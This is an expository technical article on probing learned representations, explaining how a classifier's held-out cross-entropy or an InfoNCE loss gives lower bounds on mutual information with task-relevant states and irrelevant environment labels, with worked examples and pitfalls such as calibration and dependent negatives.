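# Measuring task-relevant and task-irrelevant information in learned representations with a classifier's loss

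## What is being measured, and why would anyone want to measure it?

A neural network that acts on images first turns each image into a shorter list of numbers, its representation, and computes everything else from that list. The network learns how to produce these numbers during training, and a person can learn almost nothing by looking at them. Probing is a method for finding out what information they contain. Researchers stop training the network, collect its representations for many images, and train a second, small network to predict a known fact about each image from its representation. If the small network predicts well on new images, the representation holds information about that fact. With a suitable measure of error, researchers can also express the amount of information as a number with a unit.

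One use of the method is in visual control, where a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to control a body using camera images. For example, the agent might push a cart left or right along a track, earning reward for keeping a pole hinged to the cart upright, while a video of street traffic plays in the background. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) points out that in the standard CartPole benchmark, the cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the immediate reward, while predicting the return (the total reward still to come) also requires their velocities. A good representation would therefore hold those four numbers and ignore the traffic.

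Agents often fail to do this. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Task-relevant Representations for Generalization via Characteristic Functions of Reward Sequence Distributions*, blame irrelevant visual factors, such as moving backgrounds and the colour of the controlled object, because a minor change in them can keep an agent from extracting task-relevant information in a new environment. Zhang and colleagues describe a worse case, in which the training environments contain a coincidence that later disappears. If the traffic video happened to brighten whenever the pole stood upright, an agent could do well in training by reacting to brightness.

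The test that matters in the end is whether the pole stays up when a new video plays, but the pole can fall for more than one reason. The representation may have lost the pole's angle, or it may hold the angle well along with a lot of information about the traffic in the video, and the layers that compute the action may have come to depend on the traffic. Distinguishing these cases requires two measurements on the representation, one of its information about the pole and one of its information about the video.

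### Encoder and probe

The part of the network that maps an observation to a representation is the encoder. For the measurement, researchers freeze it, which means that its weights no longer change. Then they run it over a set of images and store each representation, written Z, next to a label. In the pole example one label is the index of the video that was playing, the environment label E. It costs nothing, since the experimenter chose the video. The other is the true state S, the simulator's own record of positions and velocities. (On a real robot somebody would have to measure S with instruments, which is one reason why this work lives in simulators.)

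A probe is a separate classifier or scoring network that researchers train on the stored representations to predict the label. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The comparison holds only if the probe never influences the model, though the probe may have adjustable parameters of its own. If training the probe could alter the encoder, the encoder would adapt to make the probe's predictions more accurate, and the result would describe the altered network instead of the original one.

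Alain and Bengio used the simplest kind of probe, a linear one, which multiplies the representation by a matrix, adds a constant vector, and converts the results into probabilities over the possible labels. Training such a probe is a convex problem, so it has no poor local minima. A probe may also have several layers, which lets it detect patterns that a linear one misses. In either case, the score that matters is the one on held-out images, which the probe was not trained on.

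### The block model of observations

To define "the pole" and "the video" precisely, both Yang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues start from the block Markov decision process, which Zhang and colleagues credit to Du and colleagues (2019). A Markov decision process is the usual formal description of a control task, consisting of states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. In the block version, the agent receives an observation rather than the state, and each observation determines the state that produced it. All the images that one state can produce form a block, so no image belongs to two blocks. Two images with the cart and pole in the same configuration but different traffic behind them are in the same block.

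Yang and colleagues write the observation as

o = g(s, x)

where s is the true state and x is the visual factor, meaning whatever else shapes the image. They also strengthen the assumption, so that each image determines x as well as s. In principle, then, one can take any image apart into its two ingredients without error.

What distinguishes one environment from another is how x behaves. In the model of Yang and colleagues, the probability of the next observation o′ and reward r, after action a in environment e, splits into two factors:

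pᵉ(o′, r | o, a) = p(s′, r | s, a) · qᵉ(x′ | x)

The superscript e appears only in the second factor on the right-hand side. The cart obeys the same physics whichever video is playing, and pushing the cart doesn't affect the video. Zhang and colleagues instead put the dependence on e in the rule that turns a state into an image, then relax their model so that the irrelevant variables can also have their own dynamics in each environment. Both versions keep the state and its dynamics the same across environments.

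A single still photograph of a cart and pole does not show how fast either is moving, so it does not determine a state that includes velocities, as the assumption requires. The usual fix is to treat a few consecutive frames as one observation. Without a fix like this, one observation could belong to several states with different expected returns, and Zhang and colleagues note that learning to predict the return may then be ill-posed. There is also a small gap between x and E. An image determines the visual factor but not always which video is playing, since two of the videos could both contain a plain black frame.

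### Entropy, mutual information and cross-entropy

The unit of measurement comes from information theory. The entropy of a variable Y is the average uncertainty about its value:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

with the sum running over the possible values. Claude Shannon, who founded the field with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), observed that the base of the logarithm only fixes the unit. Base 2 gives bits. Base e gives what he called natural units, now nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Nats are convenient here because machine-learning software computes its losses with natural logarithms.

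A fair coin has entropy ln 2 = 0.693 nats. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.325 nats, since its result is mostly predictable. For 20 equally likely environments, the label has entropy H(E) = ln 20 = 2.996 nats, the maximum for any distribution over 20 environments.

Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

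where H(Y | Z) is the entropy of Y that remains, on average, once Z is known. Suppose a friend reports the result of a fair coin toss and gets it right nine times in ten, erring equally often on heads and tails. After the report 0.325 nats of uncertainty remain, so the report holds 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats about the toss. It is perhaps surprising that a report which is 90 per cent reliable conveys barely more than half of the available information.

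Now suppose the 20 background videos fall into four colour groups of five, and the representation reveals only the video's colour group. Five equally likely videos remain, so I(Z; E) = ln 20 − ln 5 = ln 4 = 1.386 nats. *Information measures* (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, 2016) proves that mutual information is symmetric in its two variables, is zero exactly when they are independent, and never exceeds the entropy of a discrete variable. Any representation's information about the environment label therefore lies between 0 and ln 20 = 2.996 nats.

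These quantities depend on the true probabilities, which nobody knows for a trained encoder. Researchers can instead score a probe's predictions. The natural score is the cross-entropy, the average of minus the log of the probability that the probe gives to the correct answer. For example, a forecaster who gives each side of a fair coin probability one half scores 0.693 nats, which equals the entropy. A forecaster who gives heads probability 0.9 scores 0.105 on half of the tosses and 2.303 on the other half, an average of 1.204. Cross-entropy penalizes misplaced confidence heavily and has no upper limit.

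For the 20 environments, a probe that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of ln 20 = 2.996 nats. If the representation reveals only the colour group, a probe that assigns probability 1/5 to each video in the right group has a loss of ln 5 = 1.609 nats, and the drop between the two equals the mutual information. A worse probe would show a smaller drop. No probe can on average do better than the true conditional probabilities, so ln 20 minus the probe's expected loss is in general a lower bound on I(Z; E).

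This fixed scale helps with a complaint Belinkov (2021) makes in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, that it is hard to tell whether a probe's score, such as 87.8, is high or low. For the environment label, the entropy gives at least one reference point, since a probe could reach a loss near 2.996 nats while ignoring its input.

### What an encoder can and cannot do to information

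An encoder computes Z from the image O and from nothing else. The environment affects Z only by way of the image, so the three variables form a chain, E → O → Z. The data-processing inequality then gives

I(Z; E) ≤ I(O; E)

A representation computed from an image cannot hold more information about the environment than the image does. The proof is short enough to give. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes count the information that O and Z jointly hold about E in two ways, once starting from O and once starting from Z:

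I(O; E) + I(Z; E | O) = I(Z; E) + I(O; E | Z)

The terms with a bar are conditional mutual informations, which measure the information two variables share once a third is known. On the left, I(Z; E | O) is zero because the encoder computes Z from the image O, so Z adds nothing once O is known. On the right, I(O; E | Z) cannot be negative, so the inequality follows. I(O; E | Z) is the information about the environment that the encoder discarded. If no two videos share a frame, the image contains all 2.996 nats about E, and an encoder that keeps only the colour group discards 1.609 of them.

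Only the current observation can tell a frozen encoder which environment an image comes from, even though the encoder was trained on thousands of frames from these videos. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, which are the same for every image and so cannot distinguish one environment from another. This also holds for an agent that remembers earlier frames, if those frames are counted as part of the observation.

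The same argument holds with S in place of E, except that positions and velocities are continuous, so the information about the state in a noiseless image has no finite upper bound like ln 20.

An encoder can therefore keep information, lose it, or make it easier to read, and the last of these matters a good deal for probing. Alain and Bengio illustrate it by comparing a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump holds at least as much information as the picture, but only the picture would let a person recognise the lion in time. Their experiments show the same effect in a small convolutional network for recognising handwritten digits. Before any training, passing the images through the network's randomly initialised layers cut the error of a linear probe from 8 per cent to 2 per cent. The layers rearranged the information about the digits into a form that a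 linear probe could use, since random layers cannot have added any.

In ResNet-50, a trained image classifier, Alain and Bengio found that the probe's error fell from 94 per cent after the first residual block to 31 per cent after the sixteenth. Part of that fall may come from their procedure. To keep the probes small, they pooled each channel over the whole image, so the early probes received 256 numbers and the last ones 2,048. But the error also fell where the layers were the same size, from 77 to 51 per cent over six consecutive blocks with 1,024 channels each. Since information about the class cannot increase from one layer to the next, a falling error must mean that the information becomes easier for the probe to read. A probe's loss depends on both what information is present and how accessible it is to that particular probe.

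### Where the measurement comes from

Probes became common in the study of language. Belinkov traces them to two 2015 papers, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed vectors that represent words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Others soon did the same with the hidden states of translation systems, and Alain and Bengio independently proposed the idea for vision. Researchers now probe large language models too. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on finding security flaws in program code, describes the typical arrangement, in which a linear probe after each layer predicts a simple characteristic, such as the number of lines in a piece of code.

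Most of this work reported accuracy. Belinkov notes that training a probe can also be seen as estimating the mutual information between the representation and the property. This view connects probing to an older line of theory. In 1999 Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced the information bottleneck, which looks for a compressed version of one variable that retains as much information as possible about a second, relevant one. A later variant by Gal Chechik and Tishby keeps information about one target and removes information about another. With the true state as the first target and the environment label as the second, this is the goal in the pole example. Yang and colleagues trained their agents on rewards rather than on that objective, which would have required the labels during training. They used the labels afterwards, in probes for the state and for which of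 20 unseen environments an image came from.

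## Why does a classifier's loss give a lower bound on mutual information?

I(Z; E) is at least ln 20 minus the probe's expected loss. The proof is short and works for any variable with finitely many values (a continuous state needs a different kind of probe). It also gives an exact expression for the gap between the bound and I(Z; E).

### The proof

Let p(e | z) be the true probability that environment e is playing when the encoder's output is z, and let q(e | z) be the probability that the probe gives to e. Nobody knows p, which depends on the encoder, the videos and the way the researchers collected the images. But p determines the mutual information, since

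I(Z; E) = H(E) − H(E | Z)

and H(E | Z) is the average of −ln p(E | Z). The probe's expected loss, L, is the same average with q in place of p. Because −ln q equals −ln p plus ln(p/q),

L = H(E | Z) + average of ln [p(E | Z) / q(E | Z)]

For any one representation, the average in the last term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence for short:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(e) ln [p(e) / q(e)]

The KL divergence is the extra average loss a forecaster incurs by predicting q when the truth is p. A forecaster who gives heads probability 0.9 for a fair coin has an average loss of 1.204 nats. The coin's entropy is 0.693 nats, so the KL divergence is 0.511 nats.

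A KL divergence is never negative. To see why, take the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, and set x = q/p:

−KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(e) ln [q(e) / p(e)] ≤ Σ p(e) [q(e) / p(e) − 1] = Σ q(e) − Σ p(e) ≤ 0

The last step holds because the sums run over the labels that are possible, so the p(e) add up to one and the q(e) to at most one. The divergence is zero only when q and p agree everywhere. Putting the pieces together,

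I(Z; E) = H(E) − L + average KL ≥ H(E) − L

The average KL divergence over all representations is the KL gap, the exact amount by which H(E) − L understates the mutual information.

For the encoder that reveals only the video's colour group, I(Z; E) = 1.386 nats. A probe could always identify the right group but give one of its five members probability 1/2 and the other four 1/8 each, even though all five are equally likely. Its loss would then be 0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln 8 = 1.802 nats, and the bound would be 2.996 − 1.802 = 1.194 nats. This is 0.193 nats below the true mutual information. The difference is the KL gap, and it comes entirely from the probe's uneven probabilities within the group.

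Barber and Agakov introduced the bound in *The IM Algorithm* (2003) to design an encoder that sends as much information as possible through a noisy channel. They could not compute the mutual information because the true posterior p was intractable, so they replaced p with a decoder q of their choosing. They then improved the decoder and the encoder in turn, raising the bound each time. A probing experiment trains only the decoder, since the encoder is frozen.

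Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied the bound to probing in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They argued that a probe should aim to estimate mutual information. Because every probe gives a valid lower bound, they concluded that the one with the lowest expected loss gives the tightest bound, however complex it is. This went against the custom of preferring simple probes.

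Their experiments also show how the KL gap can mislead a comparison. They probed for a word's part of speech in BERT, a language model whose representation of a word depends on the sentence around it, and in fastText, a baseline that gives each word one fixed vector. If BERT never produces the same vector for two different words, one can in principle recover the word from its BERT vector and look up the fastText vector, so BERT's vectors must contain at least as much information about part of speech. Yet the estimate for BERT was slightly lower in six of the eleven languages, which Pimentel and colleagues attribute to a larger KL gap for the BERT probe. The difference between two lower bounds does not bound the difference in information, and it can even have the wrong sign.

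Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, rearranged the identity to make the same ambiguity explicit:

L = H(E) − I(Z; E) + average KL

When two representations give different losses, the lower loss can come from a representation with more information or from a probe that fits better. The bound still holds for each representation, because the KL gap cannot be negative. If Z held no information about E, even a perfect probe would have an expected loss of H(E), so an expected loss below H(E) shows that Z holds some information about E.

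### Turning a measured loss into nats

With 20 equally likely environments, the label's entropy is ln 20 ≈ 2.996 nats. If the classifier's loss is 0.5 nats, the representation contains at least 2.996 − 0.5 = 2.50 nats of information about the label, or 83 per cent of that entropy. If the loss is 2.9 nats, the bound is only 0.10 nats. Above 2.996 nats, the bound is negative and tells us nothing new, since mutual information is never below zero. The representation may still contain information about the label. Barber and Agakov got some negative bounds when they compared decoders for mobile-phone signals, and left a few of them out of their plot.

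These conversions assume that the measured loss is a fair estimate of L, the average loss over every image that the data collection could produce. The average over held-out images is a fair estimate, and it converges on L as the number of images grows. The average over the training images can be too low because the probe can memorise their labels. Suppose an encoder ignored its image and output fresh random numbers each time. Its representations would hold no information about the video, but a large enough probe could memorise each training vector's label and reach a training loss of zero. Subtracting that loss from ln 20 would give an estimate of 2.996 nats of information. On new images, the same probe's average loss could not be below 2.996 nats.

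Choosing between probes also requires held-out data. For each estimate, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes, picked the one with the lowest cross-entropy on a validation set, and reported its cross-entropy on a separate test set. In control tasks, consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a test frame that lies between two training frames is hardly new. It is safer to hold out whole episodes.

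The bound also depends on the label's entropy, H(E). Suppose that one video plays half of the time and the other 19 share the rest equally. H(E) is then 2.165 nats. A probe that ignores the representation and always outputs these frequencies also has a loss of 2.165, so the correct bound is zero. Subtracting the loss from ln 20 instead would give 0.83 nats. The easy way to avoid this error is to collect the same number of images from each environment, which fixes H(E) at ln 20. Researchers who cannot choose the labels have to estimate the entropy. Pimentel and colleagues estimated it from the label frequencies in their data. This method slightly underestimates the entropy on average, so the estimated bound tends to be too low rather than too high.

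The bound depends on H(E), so raw losses from datasets with different entropies are not comparable. A loss of 1.0 nat means the representation contains at least 2.00 nats of information when there are 20 balanced environments, but only at least 0.61 when there are five. In the Korean results of Pimentel and colleagues, BERT's loss was lower for parts of speech (0.33 bits) than for dependency labels, which give the grammatical relation between two words (0.40 bits). But the bound is higher for dependency labels (3.77 bits) than for parts of speech (2.71 bits), because their entropy is 4.17 bits rather than 3.04.

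Dividing the bound by H(E) gives the share of the label's entropy that the probe accounts for. For Korean the shares are 89 and 90 per cent. Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) report their results in this normalised form in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* and consider it easier to interpret. The share doesn't show the absolute amount of information, since a share of one half is 0.35 nats for two equally likely environments and 1.50 nats for 20. When two encoders are tested on the same balanced set of environments, this conversion is unnecessary because the difference in loss is the difference between the bounds.

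### A good guesser with an empty bound

A probe can have a high loss even when its accuracy, the share of images for which its most probable label is correct, is also high. Suppose a probe is right on 90 per cent of images and always gives each of the 19 labels it doesn't choose a probability of 10⁻¹⁴. Its loss is practically zero when it is right and 14 × ln 10 = 32.2 nats when it is wrong, so the average is about 3.2 nats. The bound is then 2.996 − 3.224 = −0.23 nats, which is uninformative because mutual information is never negative, although the representation plainly holds a lot of information about the environment.

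One can recover most of that information from the accuracy alone with Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano proposed in 1952 and, according to *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (2012), formally published in 1961. Let Ê be the probe's guess, P its error rate and K the number of labels. Then

H(E | Ê) ≤ H₂(P) + P ln(K − 1)

where H₂(P) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability P. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain the two terms as two questions. To find the true label when one knows the guess, first ask whether the guess is right, which leaves an uncertainty of H₂(P). In the fraction P of cases where it is wrong, K − 1 labels remain, with an uncertainty of at most ln(K − 1).

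For P = 0.1 and K = 20, the right-hand side is 0.325 + 0.1 × 2.944 = 0.620 nats. The guess is a function of the representation and cannot hold more information than it, so

I(Z; E) ≥ I(Ê; E) ≥ 2.996 − 0.620 = 2.38 nats

Scarlett and Cevher also give a simpler version for balanced labels, (1 − P) ln K − ln 2, which yields only 2.00 nats here. The full version is the tightest bound that accuracy alone can support. *Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018) states that the right-hand side is the exact maximum of the conditional entropy at a given error rate, so in some cases with 90 per cent accuracy the guess holds only 2.38 nats.

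How far apart can accuracy and loss be in general? Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, derived limits on the estimate H(E) − L for a probe with accuracy a that never gives the true label a probability below ε:

H(E) − a ln K + (1 − a) ln ε < H(E) − L < H(E) − (1 − a) ln 2

The true label must have a probability above 1/K when the classifier ranks it first, and below 1/2 when it does not. With K = 20 balanced labels, 90 per cent accuracy and a minimum predicted probability of ε = 10⁻¹⁴, the estimate could lie anywhere between −2.92 and 2.93 nats. Choi and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy is better justified in theory and that accuracy is a useful but loose substitute.

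In their experiment on a speech model, accuracy and estimated mutual information disagreed slightly. They compared a linear probe with fine-tuning, in which the layers above the chosen one also train and in effect become part of the probe. On word recognition, fine-tuning always gave the higher estimate of mutual information, but its accuracy was slightly lower than the linear probe's in the earlier layers. Zhu and Rudzicz found a weaker relation between accuracy and cross-entropy. They scored more than 10,000 probe configurations on part-of-speech tagging by how much better each did on the real labels than on random ones, measuring this margin once in accuracy and once in cross-entropy. The rank correlation between the two margins, which would be 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.13 in English and 0.06 in French and Spanish.

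Stańczak and colleagues reported an extreme divergence of the kind that Choi and colleagues later thought possible but unlikely in practice. They probed a multilingual version of BERT for 29 grammatical attributes across six languages, using subsets of its 768 dimensions. They compared their own probe with one that models the representations of each class as a Gaussian distribution. On random subsets of 250 dimensions, the Gaussian probe was right 88 per cent of the time on average, and their own probe 86 per cent. Their own probe's bound was 54 per cent of the labels' entropy, while the Gaussian probe's average bound was about minus 62 times the entropy. With all 768 dimensions, the Gaussian probe was still 87 per cent accurate, but its bound fell to minus 1,067 times the entropy. Extra dimensions cannot reduce the information in a representation, so the fall must come from the probe. Stańczak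 and colleagues attributed it to dimensions that do not follow a Gaussian distribution, and concluded that the probe's accuracy comes with worse calibration.

### Recalibrating the probabilities

A probe is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies of the labels. For example, if it gives the seventh video a probability of 0.9 for some set of images, that video should be playing in 90 per cent of them. The overconfident probe above is not calibrated, because it is almost certain of every guess but wrong on a tenth of them.

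The repair is to keep its guesses and change its confidence. If one gives the guess a probability of 0.9 and each of the other 19 labels 0.1/19, the loss becomes

0.9 × (−ln 0.9) + 0.1 × ln 190 = 0.620 nats

and the bound rises from −0.23 to 2.38. This is the figure from Fano's inequality, and the agreement is no coincidence. For any error rate P, a probe that gives its guess a probability of 1 − P and spreads P evenly over the rest has a loss of exactly H₂(P) + P ln(K − 1). Since no probe can have an expected loss below the conditional entropy, Fano's inequality follows from the KL argument.

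In practice, researchers use temperature scaling, which divides the logarithms of all the probabilities by one number, the temperature, and then rescales the resulting probabilities so that they sum to one. This keeps the labels in the same order, so the accuracy doesn't change. For the overconfident probe, a temperature of 6.27 lowers near-certain probabilities to 0.9 and gives the same loss of 0.620.

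A calibrated probe can give a much higher lower bound than Fano's inequality if its confidence varies from image to image. Suppose a probe is certain and correct on 80 per cent of images, and on the rest it assigns equal probability to two videos, each of which is correct half of the time. Its accuracy is also 90 per cent, but its loss is only 0.2 × ln 2 = 0.14 nats, so its bound is 2.86 nats. The extra half a nat comes from information about which guesses are doubtful and which second video to consider, which accuracy does not measure.

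The temperature is also a fitted parameter, so researchers must fit it on images that they use neither to train the probe nor to report its loss. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026), a study of models that choose between given options, reserves every fifth row of its validation data for calibration. It also notes that a single temperature cannot correct both overconfidence on one source of data and underconfidence on another. Similarly, a probe that is overconfident on ten of the videos and underconfident on the other ten would need a more flexible correction.

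Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking Early Stopping* why it helps to calibrate a classifier as a separate step. Cross-entropy is the sum of a calibration error, which the best possible recalibration would remove, and a refinement error, which is the entropy of the label given the classifier's output. When they trained an image classifier, the two errors reached their minimums at different times, and neither was at its minimum when validation loss was lowest. They therefore recommend stopping training when the loss after temperature scaling is lowest, and then calibrating. This lowered test loss across several kinds of model and data, and a lower test loss gives a tighter bound when the classifier is a probe.

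Subtracting the refinement error from H(E) gives the mutual information between the label and the probe's output. A perfectly recalibrated probe therefore measures all the information about the label in its output, but this may be less than the representation holds. If the probe's layers cannot detect the pattern in Z that distinguishes two videos, its output is the same for both, and recalibration cannot separate them.

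## How is the bound obtained when the variable is a continuous state?

A classifier for the environment label has one output per video, but a pole's angle has no fixed set of classes. The simulator records the angle as a decimal number, and hardly any two images have exactly the same value, so a classifier with one class per recorded angle would have no class for most held-out images.

The label's entropy has no good replacement either. The usual counterpart for a continuous variable is the differential entropy

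h(S) = −∫ p(s) ln p(s) ds

where p(s) is the probability density of the state. If the angle is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of width w, then h(S) = ln w. For a range of half a radian this is ln 0.5 = −0.69 nats. In degrees the same range is 28.65 wide, and the differential entropy is 3.36 nats. A quantity that can be negative, and that changes when someone switches from radians to degrees, does not measure how much there is to know about the angle.

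Mutual information does not depend on the units of the state. It is the difference between two differential entropies, h(S) − h(S | Z), and a change of units shifts both by the same amount. If a representation narrows the angle to a tenth of its range, it holds ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats about the angle, whether the angle is measured in radians or degrees. We therefore need a loss that doesn't depend on the units either. The most common choice is InfoNCE, which *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced for training encoders to predict the later part of a signal, such as a speech recording, from the earlier part. Here it trains only the probe.

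### Picking the true state out of K candidates

Take an image with representation z and true state s. Draw K − 1 other states independently from the same distribution of states, and shuffle all K together. The K − 1 added states are the negatives, and the probe has to find the match. It does so with a scoring function f(s, z), which assigns a positive number to any pair of a state and a representation. Dividing each candidate's score by the sum of all K scores turns the scores into probabilities (a softmax), and the loss is the usual cross-entropy:

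L = average of −ln [f(s, z) / Σ f(s′, z)]

The sum runs over all K candidates s′, including the match. For example, if the match scores 8 and three negatives score 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the match gets a probability of 0.8 and the loss is 0.22 nats. A function that gives every candidate the same score has a loss of ln K. The bound is

I(Z; S) ≥ ln K − L

Van den Oord and colleagues used a simple score, the exponential of a bilinear form, in which a matrix maps one vector into the space of the other and the dot product of the two is then taken. This would work badly on a raw angle, because for a given representation the score only rises or only falls as the angle increases, so it could never be highest for a pole in the middle of its range. It is better to pass the state and the representation through separate small networks and take the exponential of the dot product of the two outputs. This form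 also takes little compute, because each state in a batch of K images can serve as the match for its own representation and as a negative for the other K − 1, and one matrix multiplication gives all K² scores.

### Proof

The proof treats the matching problem as a label problem. The label is D, the position of the match in the shuffled list. The probe predicts D from the list of candidates, C, and the representation, Z. All K positions are equally likely, so H(D) = ln K, and the bound for labels gives

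I(D; C, Z) ≥ ln K − L

It remains to show that I(D; C, Z) cannot exceed I(Z; S). Split it into the information from the list alone and the information that Z adds:

I(D; C, Z) = I(D; C) + I(D; Z | C)

The first term on the right is zero. Wherever the match sits, the list consists of K independent draws from the same distribution, so the list alone gives no clue to the position. Now count the information that the list and the position together hold about Z:

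I(D, C; Z) = I(C; Z) + I(D; Z | C)

Anyone who knows both the list and the position knows the matching state S. The position and the other states have nothing to do with the image, so they add nothing to this, and the left-hand side equals I(Z; S). Therefore

I(Z; S) = I(C; Z) + I(D; C, Z) ≥ I(D; C, Z) ≥ ln K − L

The argument from the position of the match holds for every K and every scoring function. Choi and Kwak (2026), in *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations*, give the more common derivation, which they take from van den Oord and colleagues. It replaces the sum over the negatives with its expected value, an approximation that is good only when K is large.

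It also shows exactly how much the bound leaves out. This amount is the KL gap of the scoring function, as with labels, plus I(C; Z), the information about Z in a list whose match is unmarked. With only two candidates, the list carries a good deal of information about the image, since one of the two states must belong to it. With thousands of candidates, every list looks much like every other, and I(C; Z) is close to zero. This is why the bound becomes tighter as the number of candidates, K, grows, as van den Oord and colleagues note.

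Suppose the scoring function is perfect for the earlier representation, which narrows the angle to a tenth of its range. It then gives the same score to every candidate in the right tenth and practically nothing to the others. With K = 10, about one negative on average falls in the same tenth as the match, so the loss is 0.53 nats and the bound is 2.30 − 0.53 = 1.77 nats. With K = 256, about 25 negatives fall there. The loss rises to 3.26 nats, but the bound also rises, to 2.28 nats (5.55 − 3.26, computed from unrounded values), which is very close to the true 2.30. So, as with labels of different entropies, raw losses for different values of K are not comparable.

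### What the best scoring function computes

Suppose that the match is candidate number i. Given z, the probability density of the whole list is then p(sᵢ | z) for the match, multiplied by p(s) for each of the negatives. Dividing by the product of p(s) over all K candidates, which is the same for every i, leaves the ratio p(sᵢ | z) / p(sᵢ). Since all positions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

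probability that candidate i is the match = [p(sᵢ | z) / p(sᵢ)] / Σ [p(sⱼ | z) / p(sⱼ)]

with the sum over all K candidates. The probe outputs exactly these probabilities if its score is

f(s, z) = c(z) · p(s | z) / p(s)

where c(z) is any positive factor that does not depend on the candidate. Such a factor appears in every term of the softmax and cancels.

The best score is thus a density ratio, which measures how much more probable a state is given the representation than in general. For the representation that reveals a tenth of the range, the ratio is 10 inside that tenth and 0 outside it. Switching from radians to degrees divides both densities by 57.3 and leaves the ratio unchanged, so the problem with differential entropy does not arise. The average of the log of this ratio over matching pairs is the mutual information.

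Van den Oord and colleagues point out that the best scoring function does not depend on the number of negatives, so a researcher can train one with 256 candidates and compute its held-out loss with 4,096. The bound is still valid with the larger list, but a function that separates 256 candidates well enough may make errors that only appear among 4,096.

### The ceiling at ln K

With K = 256 and a held-out loss of 1.5 nats, the representation holds at least about 4.05 nats of information about the state (ln 256 − 1.5). Even with zero loss, the bound can't exceed ln 256, or about 5.55 nats, for any encoder, because the probe chooses among only 256 possible answers.

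A representation can easily hold more information than this about a state. If it gives the cart's position, the pole's angle and the two velocities each to within a twentieth of its range, and the four numbers are independent and evenly spread, it holds 4 × ln 20 = 11.98 nats. Two encoders, one with 7 nats about the state and one with 12, could both have losses close to zero at K = 256, so the measurement would show almost no difference between them.

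Certifying 10 nats with a loss of zero requires the number of candidates, K, to be at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the loss is 1.5 nats, K must be about 99,000. Each additional nat multiplies the required K by 2.72. The candidates must also be independent draws from the distribution of states, and successive frames from a few episodes are not independent.

### Negatives from neighbouring frames

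The proof requires the negatives to be independent draws from the same distribution as the match. Van den Oord and colleagues define their negatives this way, and Choi and Kwak state independence as an assumption. This assumption is easy to violate in control data, because the most convenient source of other states is the rest of the same episode.

Suppose a researcher uses the next 15 frames as negatives for each image, and the pole tilts further in every frame. The match is always the most upright of the 16 candidates, so a scoring function that strongly favours upright poles always gives it the highest score without using the representation. The loss is close to zero and the supposed bound is close to ln 16 = 2.77 nats, even for an encoder that outputs the same vector for every image. The term I(D; C) should be zero but is as large as it can be.

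Using neighbouring frames can also make the estimate too low. Suppose the match is at a random place in a run of 256 consecutive frames, and the angle stays within one tenth of its range for the whole run. A representation that reveals only which tenth the angle is in does not help find the match, so its loss is ln 256 and the estimate is zero instead of 2.30 nats. In this case, the estimate measures how well the representation separates moments within a run. It remains a lower bound on I(Z; S) as long as the representation depends on the run only through the matching state.

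The remedy is to draw negatives at random from all the held-out episodes and to keep those that happen to resemble the match. The loss from confusing nearly identical states is part of the calculation. If one removed every negative in the same tenth of the range as the match, the loss in the earlier example would fall from 3.26 nats to zero, and the formula would give 5.55 nats for a representation that holds 2.30.

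These rules apply to measurement, and good negatives for training an encoder may be quite different. Van den Oord and colleagues trained speech encoders with negatives from several sources, then used a linear classifier to identify which of 41 speech sounds was spoken. Accuracy was 65.2 per cent when all the negatives came from the same recording as the match, and 64.6 per cent when they came from a mixture of speakers. When the current recording was excluded from the mixture, accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent, presumably because the speaker's voice was then often enough to identify the match. Negatives from the same recording evidently help an encoder learn about speech sounds, but the experiment compared accuracy, so it doesn't show whether ln K − L is a valid bound with those negatives.

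One can test for part of the problem by replacing every representation with the same constant vector and retraining the scoring function. With proper negatives, its expected loss can't be below ln K. In the falling-pole example, the loss would be close to zero, which would expose the error. But the test does not detect every kind of dependence, as the case of repeated labels shows.

### Repeated labels

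InfoNCE also applies to a discrete variable such as the environment label. With 20 equally likely videos and 256 candidates, a typical list contains the correct label about 14 times, once as the match and about 13 times among the negatives. Any scoring function gives these identical copies the same score, so at best it divides the probability equally among them.

The loss therefore has a minimum well above zero. Since I(Z; E) is at most ln 20, the bound implies that L is at least ln 256 − ln 20 = 2.55 nats. Averaging over the number of copies in a random list gives an exact minimum of about 2.59 nats, so a perfect representation would get an estimate of 2.96 nats, just below the true value of 3.00. The bound still holds with repetitions, as long as they stay in the list.

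Removing negatives with the correct label as apparent mistakes invalidates the bound, because the remaining negatives then depend on the match and ln K is no longer the right constant. A perfect scoring function would have a loss of zero, and ln 256 − L would give 5.55 nats of information about a label whose entropy is 3.00 nats. The test with a constant vector would hardly reveal the error. About 243 candidates remain on average, so a probe with no information has a loss of about 5.49 nats instead of 5.55, a difference of only 0.05.

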